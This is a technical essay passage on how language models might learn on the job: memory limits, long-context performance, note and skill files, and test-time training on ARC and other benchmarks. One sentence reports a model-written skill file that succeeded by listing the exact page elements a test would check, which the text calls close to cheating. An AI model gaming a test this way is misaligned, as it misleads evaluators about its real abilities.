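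$$80 \times (8 + 8) \times 128 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes} \approx 320 \text{ KB per token}$$

The weights are 70 billion numbers of 16 bits, and pretraining used 15 trillion tokens:

$$\frac{70 \times 10^{9} \times 16 \text{ bits}}{15 \times 10^{12} \text{ tokens}} \approx 0.075 \text{ bits per token}$$

Since 320 KB is about 2.6 million bits, dividing the first figure by the second gives Patel's ratio of roughly 35 million.

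The size of the cache makes it hard to keep months of experience in raw form. At 320 KB per token, the cache for about 430,000 tokens takes as much memory as the model itself. Someone who reads and writes 50,000 tokens of text a day would produce around 6 million in six months, which would need 2 terabytes of cache. Patel estimates that an hour of video is about a million tokens, so a thousand working hours of video would need more than 300 terabytes. Each worker would also need a separate cache.

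The ratio doesn't show that a model learns 35 million times more from a token in context than from one in training. Llama 3 chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 128,000, so a token can carry at most 17 bits of information. The other bits in the cache store the token in a form that every layer can use immediately, and much of this is redundant. The 0.075 bits is an average, and a model can store many bits about a fact that recurs across the web and none about a forgettable sentence. Training the same model on twice as much text would double the ratio without changing the cache. Patel also mentions methods that reduce the resources the cache needs, by compressing it or attending to only part of the context, and doubts that architecture is the main bottleneck.

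### Could a long enough context replace training?

If memory were free, a company might leave a model's weights unchanged and put everything it had seen on the job in its context. This would work only if models could use a long context well. All the models for which Dou and colleagues report solve rates by input length did worse as inputs grew. Claude Opus 4.5 had the steepest decline, over 20% between inputs of up to 15,000 tokens and those labelled as longer than 120,000. That label conflicts with the benchmark's own statistics, which give a maximum of 65,000. The category with the lowest scores also has the longest inputs, averaging 16,700 tokens against 8,300 for specialist knowledge, so some of the decline may come from harder tasks.

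Dario Amodei told Patel that quality may drop if developers train a model on short contexts and then serve it with long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skills learned on short tasks don't carry over to long ones. But if Amodei is right, developers could reduce the problem by training on longer contexts, so his remark points to a weakness in today's models more than in learning from examples in context.

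Some results favour in-context learning. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* tests systems on six sequences of related tasks, 301 tasks in all, and rewards them for using what they learned earlier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with plain in-context learning ranked first, with an average reward of 0.196. The same model inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, came third with 0.185 and cost more to run. None of the top four systems changes its weights, so their ranking doesn't show how they would compare with a system that does.

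The claim is also doubtful for inputs that fit easily in the context window. The average CL-bench input is only 10,400 tokens, and models still overlook or misapply what is in it. A window a hundred times longer would hold more material but wouldn't make models read it more carefully. Real work also involves messier material than an expert's tidy document. Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* describes a companion test of 405 tasks built from everyday messages, fragmented notes and activity records, which are closer to what a worker would accumulate in six months at an office. These results don't show that updating the weights would work better, since CL-bench did not include models fine-tuned on its documents. But even a model that read perfectly would start each session knowing nothing about the last one, unless it had notes to load or its weights had changed.

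## Keeping notes and skill files between tasks

A model with fixed weights can still carry information from one session to the next by writing it down. After a task, the software around the model prompts it to write a lesson, a procedure or a piece of working code, saves the text, and loads it into the context window when a later task seems related. Consumer chatbots remember facts about their users in a similar way, but saved text closes a skill gap only if it makes the model better at a task.

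### One cycle of note-taking

Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, built one of the simplest systems of this kind. For problem $x_i$, the model reads its current notes $M_i$ and gives an answer $\tilde{y}_i$. The same model then updates the notes, under different instructions:

$$\tilde{y}_i = \text{Gen}(x_i, M_i), \qquad M_{i+1} = \text{Cur}(M_i, x_i, \tilde{y}_i)$$

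The model isn't given the right answers, so it has to judge its own work before deciding what to keep in its notes. A second version also looks up the three most similar earlier problems and updates the notes before answering.

The clearest success came on the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24. Given 7, 7, 8 and 11, one solution is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). GPT-4o solved 10% of 100 such puzzles when it started each one from scratch. With notes it solved 99%, because early in the series it wrote a Python program that tries every combination, saved it and kept reusing it. With the same instructions but notes that always stayed empty, it solved 19%.

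Each step of the cycle can go wrong, starting with the attempt. On the Game of 24, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic by hand instead of settling on a program, and notes raised its score only from 12% to 14%. Smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini solved too few hard problems to have much worth saving. Reflection fails when the model approves a wrong answer, because the mistake then becomes advice for every similar problem.

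When a model rewrites its notes, it can lose what it recorded earlier. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which a model had 18,282 tokens of notes and an accuracy of 66.7%. At the next update, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and its accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved without notes.

Good notes also don't help if the model doesn't find them. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested human-written instruction files on 84 tasks. Performance dropped substantially when agents had to decide for themselves whether to load the files, and again when the test mixed in irrelevant files from a collection of 34,000.

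Finally, a model may load a correct note and not follow it. *Evolve Where It Matters* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose instructions required a total in US dollars. The agent saw that every order was in euros, decided that no conversion was necessary, and failed. A system that uses only the failure as evidence might rewrite a correct instruction. The paper's system first labels each instruction as followed, not followed or irrelevant to the run. Without those labels, it repaired 20.8% fewer failures in a test with GPT-5.5.

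*Dynamic Cheatsheet* included a control with improved instructions but empty notes, which produced most of the gain on 133 questions from the AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6.7% to 40.6% with notes and retrieval, but it reached 30.1% with the instructions alone, so the notes and retrieval added about 10 points of the 34. GPT-4o rose from 9.8% to 24.8%, and the instructions alone took it to 24.1%. The reasoning models that Suzgun and colleagues tried, DeepSeek R1 and o1, gained little or inconsistently.

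The big gains came on the Game of 24 and on filling in missing operators in equations. These gains amount to mastery of a task family, but both tasks suit notes unusually well, because one short program solves every case of either task and simple arithmetic is enough to check an answer.

### How much the notes depend on feedback

Zhang and colleagues designed their system, ACE, to prevent the collapse they had seen. It keeps notes as separate short entries, each with counts of how often it helped or misled the model. The model attempts a task, reviews the attempt for lessons, and drafts new entries. Ordinary code merges these into the file, so the model never rewrites all of it.

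They tested it with DeepSeek-V3.1 on three kinds of work. In AppWorld, an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email. In FiNER, it labels items in financial reports, choosing from 139 labels, and in Formula it does financial calculations. In the offline tests, the system wrote its notes beforehand from practice tasks, while in the online tests it updated them as it went. The table shows scores in per cent, with and without the system having access to the correct answers while it wrote notes.

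| Test | No notes | Notes, with answers | Notes, without answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, offline | 42.4 | 59.4 | 57.2 |
| Formula, offline | 67.5 | 85.5 | 83.0 |
| Formula, online | 67.5 | 76.5 | 78.5 |
| FiNER, offline | 70.7 | 78.3 | 71.1 |
| FiNER, online | 70.7 | 76.7 | 67.3 |

Having the correct answers hardly matters on AppWorld, because the model can learn from the errors that failed code produces. A wrong label in FiNER produces no error, and without the answers, the notes barely helped there offline and lowered the score online. Dynamic Cheatsheet without answers also did worse than the model with no notes, averaging 65.4% on the two financial tests against 69.1%.

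Building the AppWorld notes took only 357 rollouts and under three hours. Long notes cost less to reuse than their length suggests. In a test with GPT-5.1, the provider had already cached 91.8% of the input, which cut the bill for input tokens by 82.6%.

If a task gives no clear signal, a model can supply one instead. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) did this for agents that browse websites and fix software. After each task, a model reads the record of the attempt and judges whether it succeeded, without seeing the correct result. The system then extracts strategies from successes and warnings from failures, and stores each with a title and a one-sentence description. For a new task, it retrieves the most similar entries.

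On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated shops, forums and other sites, keeping notes this way raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 40.5% to 48.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 46.7% to 53.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 41.7% to 46.3%. Notes from failures added to the gain on the shopping tasks, where Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 39.0% without notes, 46.5% with notes from successes only and 49.7% with notes from both successes and failures.

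The gains came even though the judge was right only 72.7% of the time on those tasks. Ouyang and colleagues also simulated better and worse judges by flipping correct labels at random. Results were similar for judges between 70% and 90% accurate, and best with perfect labels. However, random errors are probably the least harmful kind, since they partly cancel out over many tasks. A judge that always approves the same mistake would keep adding the same bad advice to the notes.

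The evidence that these lessons help with different kinds of work is weak. *ReasoningBank* reports a gain on tasks that span several websites, but Gemini 2.5 Flash only went from solving three of the 29 tasks to solving four. On Mind2Web, another browsing test, the same model got 36.6% of individual steps right in unfamiliar domains, up from 31.9%, and completed 1.6% of whole tasks, up from 1.0%.

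### Skill files from people and from models

Companies now package such notes as skills. A skill is a folder containing a file of instructions, often with scripts, templates or reference material, which an agent can open when needed. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million skills from public code, marketplaces and partners. They then measured how much skills help agents on 87 tasks, from analysing laboratory data to detecting network intrusions, each with an automatic test.

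Human-written skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and harness. Every combination improved, by 4 to 26 percentage points. For three combinations, the researchers also had the model write its own skills. The model read the task and wrote the skill files in one session, where it was instructed not to solve the task, then attempted the task in a fresh session with only those files. The table gives pass rates in per cent.

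| Model and harness | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

The models did worse with skill files they had written themselves than with none. *SoK* (2026), a survey that describes an earlier version of the benchmark, reports a much smaller average loss of 1.3 points and calls for independent replication.

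Li and colleagues examined a small number of runs to find out why. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the solving session never opened the files. In one Claude Code run, writing the skill used up the attempt before the solver had produced anything. When models did use their files, confident errors in them carried over into the solutions. In one file, the model had written that a 3D scan was in millimetres and converted the units, which put the calculated mass off by a factor of a thousand. The researchers later changed that test to accept the millimetre reading as well, which weakens the example. The clearest success was closer to cheating, because the file listed the exact page elements that the test would check.

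This experiment is poor evidence that models can't write useful skills. If the solver never opens a file, its score should not change, yet it fell by 11 points, so something else in the set-up probably contributed. The experiment also leaves out most of the learning cycle, because the model writes its advice before attempting the task and never finds out whether the advice worked.

Tan and colleagues had models revise their skills after trying them. The first drafts, also written before any attempt, again did little on the SkillsBench tasks, changing three models' results by −4.6, +2.3 and −5.7 percentage points. Each model then revised each failed skill up to five times, seeing after every run whether it had passed. GPT-5.5 solved 39 of 87 tasks with no skill, 35 with the first drafts and 59 after the revisions. The other two models ended 22 and 25 points above their results without skills.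 Other revision methods also improved results, though by less. In the same comparison, GPT-5.5 solved 52 tasks with *CoEvoSkills* (2026), which develops its own checks alongside the skill.

Solving 59 of the 87 tasks is a 68% success rate, about what the same model and harness achieved with human-written skills. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Tan and colleagues revised each skill on the same task they then counted as solved, while the people who wrote the SkillsBench skills worked independently of the test tasks. The revised skills also got up to six attempts per task, compared with one for the no-skill result, so some of the improvement may come from trying again. The revised skills have shown only the lowest of the three grades of success.

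*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found better results for self-written skills on a different set of 20 tasks. Every method tested beat having no skill, but none was best across all tasks and models, and stronger models did not reliably write better skills. The methods helped on tasks with a clear, repeatable workflow and did poorly on open-ended ones. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) found that systems that test a skill before storing it usually beat those that store whatever the agent proposes. So the SkillsBench result holds up for untested first drafts, but later work mostly contradicts the broader reading that models can't write skills that help them.

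Researchers also disagree somewhat about how long notes should be. Zhang and colleagues argue for long, detailed ones, because models can pick out what they need. In *SkillsBench*, compact and standard-length skills added about 20 points, while the most comprehensive ones added 0.7. These skills were for different tasks, and harder tasks may come with longer documents, so length may not explain the whole gap. But the result fits the earlier finding that models overlook or misapply much of what they read.

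### Games that have to be learned by playing

ARC-AGI-3 tests learning more directly than a benchmark of office tasks. It is the successor to the visual puzzles described earlier, and consists of games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting and watching what changes. People can solve all of the games.

If a model's weights stay fixed, it can store what it learns about a game only in its context or in notes, so its score may depend partly on the software that manages them. The weights still determine what information the model picks out and how it uses what it has stored. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that anything the model learned carried over to a different game or a later session.

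The harness can affect a model's score in *SkillsBench*. With the same human-written skills, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 60.8% of tasks in Google's harness and 52.8% in OpenHands, an open-source one. GPT-5.5 did about equally well in OpenAI's harness and in OpenHands. A low score may therefore reflect the harness as much as a missing skill, and in that case a better harness would close the gap without any training.

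### The saxophone objection

Patel argues that there is a limit to what models can learn from notes and skill files. He compares the approach to teaching the saxophone by giving each beginner only written notes on the previous one's mistakes. A child learns the instrument by blowing, hearing the result and adjusting, and no set of instructions, however refined, would let the next child play Charlie Parker without practice. Patel expects text summaries to work poorly in fields other than software engineering, where the work is mostly text. Even in software engineering, he says in his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Claude Code would often undo an optimisation they had worked hard to find together, because the session summary had left out the reason for it.

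His two examples show different problems. In the Claude Code example, the model could easily have written the reason in the notes but didn't. The saxophone example involves skill that may be impossible to put into words.

A reply to the first problem is that developers can train models to take better notes, using the reinforcement learning they already have. The model attempts task $x_1$ and writes notes $n$. A fresh session then attempts a related task $x_2$ with only the notes, and training rewards success on both:

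$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau_1) + R(\tau_2)\big], \qquad \tau_1 \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_1), \quad n \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_1, \tau_1), \quad \tau_2 \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_2, n)$$

Notes earn more reward when they help the second attempt, so the model learns both to write better notes and to read them. This needs no new theory, and private information can stay in the notes and out of the weights. The student analogy is also weaker here, because the next "student" is a copy of the one who wrote the notes, with all the same abilities. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on Patel's essay, likewise thought it very plausible that better continual learning would come from building on in-context learning.

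The note-taking systems above don't test this reply, because they use prompts and don't change the model's weights. Li and colleagues mention that Anthropic has trained Claude models to be aware of the skill format, which might give them an advantage, but none is obvious in the results. In OpenHands, human-written skills added 8 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 11 for Opus 4.7, while several models from other companies gained more than 20. Training of this kind would also need pairs of related tasks and a reliable way to check both, which is easiest to arrange in programming and mathematics.

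Better notes do little to solve the second problem. With a note, a model can remember to write a search program for Sotala's sliding-tile puzzle, and a program is enough to solve it. But reading the note doesn't make the network better at keeping track of tiles. A program can't supply a skill like writing a convincing toddler, so improving at it may require practice that changes the weights.

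## Updating the weights on the task at hand

A model can also practise on a task just before answering it and lose the practice afterwards. In test-time training, software builds a small training set out of the task at hand, trains the model on it, collects an answer and discards the new weights. The model starts with weights $\theta_0$. From task $d$ the software derives a temporary training set $\mathcal{D}_d$, and training looks for

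$$\theta_d = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{z \in \mathcal{D}_d} \mathcal{L}\big(\text{LM}(z; \theta)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the penalty for wrong predictions. Training begins at $\theta_0$ and stops after a limited number of gradient steps. The model answers $d$ with $\theta_d$, and the next task begins from $\theta_0$ again.

Statisticians did something similar in the 1970s, when they fitted a separate small model around each point they wanted to predict. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to neural networks that classify images. These networks often fail on pictures that differ slightly from their training data, for instance because of blur or noise. A test picture has no label, so the method trains the network on another problem whose answer can be generated from the picture itself.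 For example, the picture can be rotated by 90 degrees and the network trained to predict the angle. This training also changes layers that the classifier uses. Accuracy rose substantially on altered pictures and stayed the same on ordinary ones. The comparison included a network that had trained on both problems but stayed fixed at test time, so the extra training problem alone does not explain the gain.

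A language model often has better material to practise on, because test-time training can turn the examples in a few-shot prompt into many exercises.

### Practising on one puzzle

Much of the evidence for language models comes from ARC, a set of grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows two or more pairs of grids, typically three, and one hidden rule turns every input grid into its output. The rule might move coloured blocks to the bottom of the grid, or give the largest shape the colour of the smallest. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver gets two attempts at the output for a new input, and every cell has to be right.

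Chollet and colleagues designed the ARC puzzles to need only knowledge that children typically have by the age of four, such as what an object is and how to count. Two people who tried the original private puzzles solved 97% and 98% of them. On the public validation set, which researchers use more often, people average 60.2%. GPT-4o solved 9.0% of that set and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 21.0%, which made ARC a clear example of a gap in the models' skills.

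Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, tried to close this gap with Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They began with ordinary fine-tuning on artificial puzzles, before the model saw any test puzzles. To make the artificial puzzles, they used Hodel's existing programs, which can generate any number of new instances of ARC's 400 public training puzzles, and added 6,426 generators written by GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They also varied the puzzles by rotating, tiling and recolouring the grids.

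At test time, the puzzle's own examples become the training set. The software removes one example $j$ and treats it as the question, with the others as demonstrations:

$$d_j = \big(\{(x_k, y_k)\}_{k \neq j},\; x_j,\; y_j\big)$$

A puzzle with examples A, B and C gives three such exercises: predict C from A and B, B from A and C, and A from B and C. A square grid has eight symmetries (the unchanged grid, three rotations and four reflections). Applying each symmetry to all the grids in each exercise gives $3 \times 8 = 24$ training sequences. Each sequence contains two demonstrations, and using both orders doubles the total to 48. Swapping colours multiplies it further. The full list of transformations also includes shifting the pattern and doubling its size. Akyürek and colleagues capped the set at 250 sequences per puzzle.

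The 24 sequences stop the model from simply memorising the grids, although they contain no more evidence about the rule than the original three pairs. If blocks fall in the original grids, they slide sideways after a 90-degree rotation, so the model has to work out the direction from the demonstrations each time.

Training penalises errors in the missing output and in the demonstration outputs, apart from the first, which nobody could infer without having seen an example:

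$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(y_{\text{test}} \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_K, y_K, x_{\text{test}}; \theta) + \sum_{k=2}^{K} \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(y_k \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_k; \theta)$$

Here $K$ is the number of demonstrations in the sequence. Every puzzle gets its own LoRA. For a matrix of original weights $W$, the model uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

where $W$ stays fixed and training changes only the narrow matrices $B$ and $A$. Their narrow side is $r = 128$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, $B$ and $A$ contain about 1 million numbers between them, against almost 17 million in $W$.

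The trained model then attempts the puzzle in several rotated and flipped versions, with the examples in two different orders for each. Software reverses the rotations and flips in the predicted grids, keeps the three most frequent predictions from each version, and submits the two most frequent overall. This vote did almost as well as an oracle that picked the correct grid whenever it was among the predictions.

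### Results on ARC

The table gives the percentage of the 400 public validation puzzles that each 8-billion-parameter system solved. BARC is a system from another group, with its own fine-tuned model and a separate component that writes a program for each puzzle.

| Fine-tuned model | Test-time training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues' | None | 18.3 |
| Akyürek and colleagues' | Their own | 47.1 |
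| BARC's | BARC's | 39.3 |
| BARC's | Akyürek and colleagues' | 53.0 |
| BARC's, with its program-writing component | Akyürek and colleagues' | 61.9 |

The ensemble in the last row matched the human average, although the paper's results table gives its score as 62.8%. It solved only 47.5% of a set of puzzles that the organisers keep private. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that these puzzles may differ more than the public ones from those the system had trained on. They had also used 80 of the public validation puzzles to choose settings such as the learning rate, which may have raised the public score a little.

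The claim of "up to six times" the accuracy of the fine-tuned baseline comes from the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, on those 80 puzzles. The paper reports that accuracy rose from 5% to 29%, but it also gives 29 as the number of puzzles solved, which would be 36% of the 80.

Akyürek and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the transformed grids, the model solved 16 fewer of the 29 puzzles. It solved 11 fewer when it trained on single input-output pairs instead of exercises with demonstrations, and 7 fewer when all puzzles shared one LoRA. ARC puzzles look alike but follow different rules, so training a shared LoRA on exercises from one puzzle can make it worse at another.

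### How much people had prepared

The software makes each training set without human help, but it follows a recipe that people designed for ARC, knowing that its puzzles usually still make sense after being rotated or recoloured. The same changes would not work for many other tasks. Sentences can't be rotated, and a chess position rotated by 90 degrees no longer fits the rules of the game.

The initial fine-tuning also matters a great deal. With the same test-time training, replacing Akyürek and colleagues' fine-tuned model with BARC's raised the score from 47.1% to 53.0%. In another comparison, models fine-tuned on different mixtures of artificial puzzles had similar scores before test-time training but quite different scores after it, so a model's initial score may not show how well fine-tuning has prepared it to learn a new puzzle. The final score fell when the mixture left out geometric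 transformations and rose when it left out the puzzles from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, perhaps because some of those puzzles had no rule that a person could infer.

The fine-tuning ran for up to 16,000 steps of 32 sequences each, or about half a million sequences, while test-time training used at most 250 per puzzle. People had already taught the model this family of tasks with a very large number of similar puzzles, and test-time training adapted it to each particular puzzle, so it would be misleading to say the model learned an unfamiliar skill from three examples.

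CompressARC, a system by Liao and Gu, works without pretraining. For each puzzle, it trains a network of 76,000 parameters from random weights, using only that puzzle as data. It takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a consumer graphics card and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set, but only 4% of ARC-AGI-2. The system still relies on human knowledge of the puzzles, because Liao and Gu built the grid symmetries into the network.

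Akyürek and colleagues' second benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, gives better evidence that the method can work without special preparation. It has 27 tasks, mostly in ordinary language, such as putting adjectives in the right order or choosing a similar film. The researchers did no initial fine-tuning and used no grid transformations. They gave Llama 3.1 8B ten examples of each task, made leave-one-out exercises from 40 random orderings of those examples, and trained a LoRA for each task.

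Average accuracy was 40.9% with no examples, 50.5% with ten examples in the context window and 57.8% after test-time training. Training on the examples as separate pairs reached only 51.5%, so most of the gain from test-time training came from practising how to use examples in context. Sharing one LoRA across all tasks helped here, unlike on ARC. The instructions make clear which task is which, and practice on logic problems with five objects helps on those with three.

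The gain varied widely between tasks. Scores rose by at least two points on 12 of the 27 tasks and fell by at least that much on two others. Matching brackets gained the most over in-context learning. The score for evaluating Boolean expressions, which combine true and false values with "and", "or" and "not", fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. Akyürek and colleagues suspect that the method suits tasks with a regular pattern and does little for step-by-step calculation, though they leave the question open. If they are right, training a model to give direct answers to Sotala's tile puzzle might not help either, since each move depends on where the earlier ones left the tiles. Their exercises contain only inputs and outputs, so the result may not apply to training on solutions with written-out reasoning.

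### Who closed the gap on ARC

Before 2024, the best systems on ARC-AGI-1 searched by brute force through combinations of simple operations, such as flipping a grid. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (McGovern, 2025) reports that these systems solved roughly 20% to 30% of the benchmark, and that entries that trained a transformer and then updated it on the test puzzles raised scores above 40%. A team called MindsAI had the highest score in the 2024 competition, 55.5%. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the organisers' report, predicted that test-time training would become the main way for language-model systems to improve on tasks beyond their pretraining.

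ARC-AGI-2 kept the format and made the rules harder. When it was released in early 2025, the previous year's methods and general language models all scored in the low single digits, in per cent. The table shows later scores. Competition entries were tested on fully private puzzles, while commercial models were tested on a semi-private set that their developers' servers process during testing, so small differences between their scores mean little.

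| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | MindsAI, with test-time training | 55.5 | – |
| December 2024 | OpenAI o3 | 87.5 | – |
| November 2025 | NVARC, with test-time training | – | 24.0 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5 | 54.2 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5 | 92.5 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5 | 90.4 |

Test-time training still led the competition in 2025. The winner, NVARC, added a large amount of synthetic data to a 2024 entry that used the method and extended it. MindsAI came third with 12.6%, using an elaborate version of the approach that had given it 55.5% on the easier puzzles.

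General models then moved far ahead. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a March survey, found that scores were 2.5 to 3 times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1 across all approaches, and took this as a sign of fundamental limits in combining rules. This pattern no longer held in July, when ARC Prize, which runs the competition and tests commercial models, listed GPT-5.6 at 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a similarly small difference for Anthropic's model.

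These general models probably did not update their weights on each puzzle. Their developers have not published every detail of how the models run, but the available evidence suggests that they reasoned for longer instead. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* groups the results of reasoning systems by how much reasoning time they use, and lists purpose-built competition entries separately. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and the Deep Think version used 138,000. In the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, the official harnesses carry forward a model's notes or earlier reasoning, which changes its context but not its weights.

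Outside companies could also raise scores without training the model. Poetiq built a harness in which a model proposes solutions, checks them against the examples and revises them. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 75% on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in this harness, and that Poetiq said the model had received no special training. The result was not from ARC Prize's official test.

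So developers closed most of this gap by training better general models before release. Some of that training may have been on ARC itself, as the colour code in Gemini 3's reasoning suggested, and the same may be true of later models. Still, this history weakens the 2024 prediction. A model evidently needs some way to adapt to each new puzzle, but a strong model can do this by reasoning in its context window.

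### The cost per task

Training and prediction for 100 puzzles took Akyürek and colleagues about 12 hours on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor. That is just over seven minutes per puzzle, or 24 cents at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. NVARC spent about 20 cents per puzzle on ARC-AGI-2.

General models cost more at the time. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% at $15.72 per puzzle. Poetiq's harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on the same benchmark from 31% to 54%, but it also raised the cost from $0.81 to $31. On ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5.2 Pro cost $11.64 per puzzle, which the survey describes as 390 times more efficient than o3 a year earlier. That implies o3 cost around $4,500 per puzzle.

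The competition's low figures partly reflect its rules. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), each entry had to solve 240 puzzles without internet access on four modest graphics processors, and the grand prize required 85% on the private set. Nobody won it in 2025. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have since passed 85% on the semi-private set, but they run on their developers' servers, so they could not enter under those conditions.

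The cost of cents per puzzle also excludes the initial fine-tuning and the work of designing it. A team can spread that expense over thousands of similar puzzles, but for an isolated gap in office work, it would probably cost more than closing the gap is worth. Test-time training is more economical when many questions share a skill. On BIG-Bench Hard, one LoRA per task served about 240 questions, whereas each ARC puzzle needs its own LoRA for one to three questions.

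### Why specialising can help

Training on the task at hand can help even when it adds no new information. *Specialization after Generalization* (Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) suggests this is because a model has to represent more concepts than it has room for. A concept here is any feature of the input that matters to the answer, such as fur or wheels in a photograph. The concepts overlap inside the network, and a single set of weights for all inputs can't fully separate them. After an update for one task, the model can ignore most concepts and represent the relevant few accurately.

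In their mathematical model, the correct answer is a weighted sum of concepts:

$$f(x) = \langle \Phi(x), w_\star \rangle$$

$\Phi(x)$ lists the strength of each of $d_1$ concepts in input $x$, and $w_\star$ gives their weights. Only $s$ of the concepts are present in any one input. The network represents the input with $d_2$ numbers, far fewer than $d_1$. Hübotter and colleagues construct a case in which one global model has an average squared error of

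$$1 - \frac{d_2}{d_1}$$

while always answering zero would give an error of 1. With 512 numbers for 4,096 concepts, the error is 0.875, so the global model has learned very little. Training instead on $k$ examples similar to the test input gives a squared error of at most the order of

$$\frac{\sigma^2 s \log(d_1/s)}{k}$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures the noise in the labels. The total number of concepts now enters only through a logarithm. The result requires that similar inputs depend on the same few concepts, and the bound becomes weak if the labels are very noisy.

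An experiment with photographs supports that assumption. For each test photograph, Hübotter and colleagues found the 50 most similar training photographs and retrained only the network's last layer on them. About 180 concepts appeared in a group like this, but a classifier that used about 40 did just as well. The retraining method raised accuracy from 78.3% to 79.4% on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, and from 98.6% to 99.0% on handwritten digits.

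The update improves performance only on the task at hand. When the researchers applied ten of the specialised digit classifiers to the whole test set, average accuracy fell to 36.4%. Discarding the update therefore protects the model's other skills, but it also loses what the model learned. A model that kept every update would need another way to prevent forgetting.

The theory also predicts smaller gains for larger models, which have more room to keep concepts apart. Hübotter and colleagues found this with images and with Qwen2.5 language models, which they trained for one step on each of 50 passages similar to the test passage. Akyürek and colleagues' results are broadly consistent with the prediction. Their 3-billion-parameter model scored higher on ARC than their 1-billion-parameter model before test-time training, but the two scored the same afterward. Hübotter and colleagues could train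 language models only up to 7 billion parameters, so their results don't show how much today's largest systems could still gain.

Their explanation covers gaps where the model already represents what it needs but other knowledge interferes. It doesn't imply that the model would gain concepts it lacks. The experiments used training examples with known answers, mostly from data the original model had already seen. ARC's rules are new, so specialisation may explain only part of the improvement there. A model in use would first have to find suitable examples, and for many tasks it would have no answers to train on.

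### Learning a document while reading it

A model can train on a long document as it reads, because the next token is always the correct answer for it to predict. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) built a model that does this. Its attention covers only about the latest 8,000 tokens, so it has to store anything it keeps from earlier text in its weights.

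The model reads in blocks of $b$ tokens, about a thousand each. After block $i$, it updates its weights with the average gradient of its prediction errors:

$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta\, \frac{1}{b} \sum_{t \in \text{block } i} \nabla \ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the penalty for the prediction of token $t$, and $\eta$ sets the step size. A document of 128,000 tokens produces about 128 updates. They change only part of each layer in the last quarter of the network. Each of those layers also has a second, fixed component, which protects what the model learned in pretraining.

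Ordinary pretraining prepares a model poorly for this, because it looks for weights that work well without any updates. Tandon and colleagues instead rehearse the whole procedure during training. They treat each training document as a test document, let the model update itself block by block, and choose the starting weights $W_0$ that minimise the total error along the way:

$$\mathcal{L}(W_0) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T/b} \; \sum_{t \in \text{block } i} \ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

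where $T$ is the length of the document. In a small test with attention removed altogether, updates from ordinary starting weights barely improved predictions. From rehearsed starting weights, the network predicted almost as well as one with full attention. Preparation by the developer is again what makes learning at test time effective, although this time it is general and involves no knowledge of a particular kind of puzzle.

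The largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 164 billion tokens. On books of up to 128,000 tokens, they predicted the text slightly better than models with full attention. At 128,000 tokens, they also processed the text 2.7 times faster, because the work per token doesn't grow with the length of the document. Their memory use doesn't grow either, unlike the size of a cache of keys and values.

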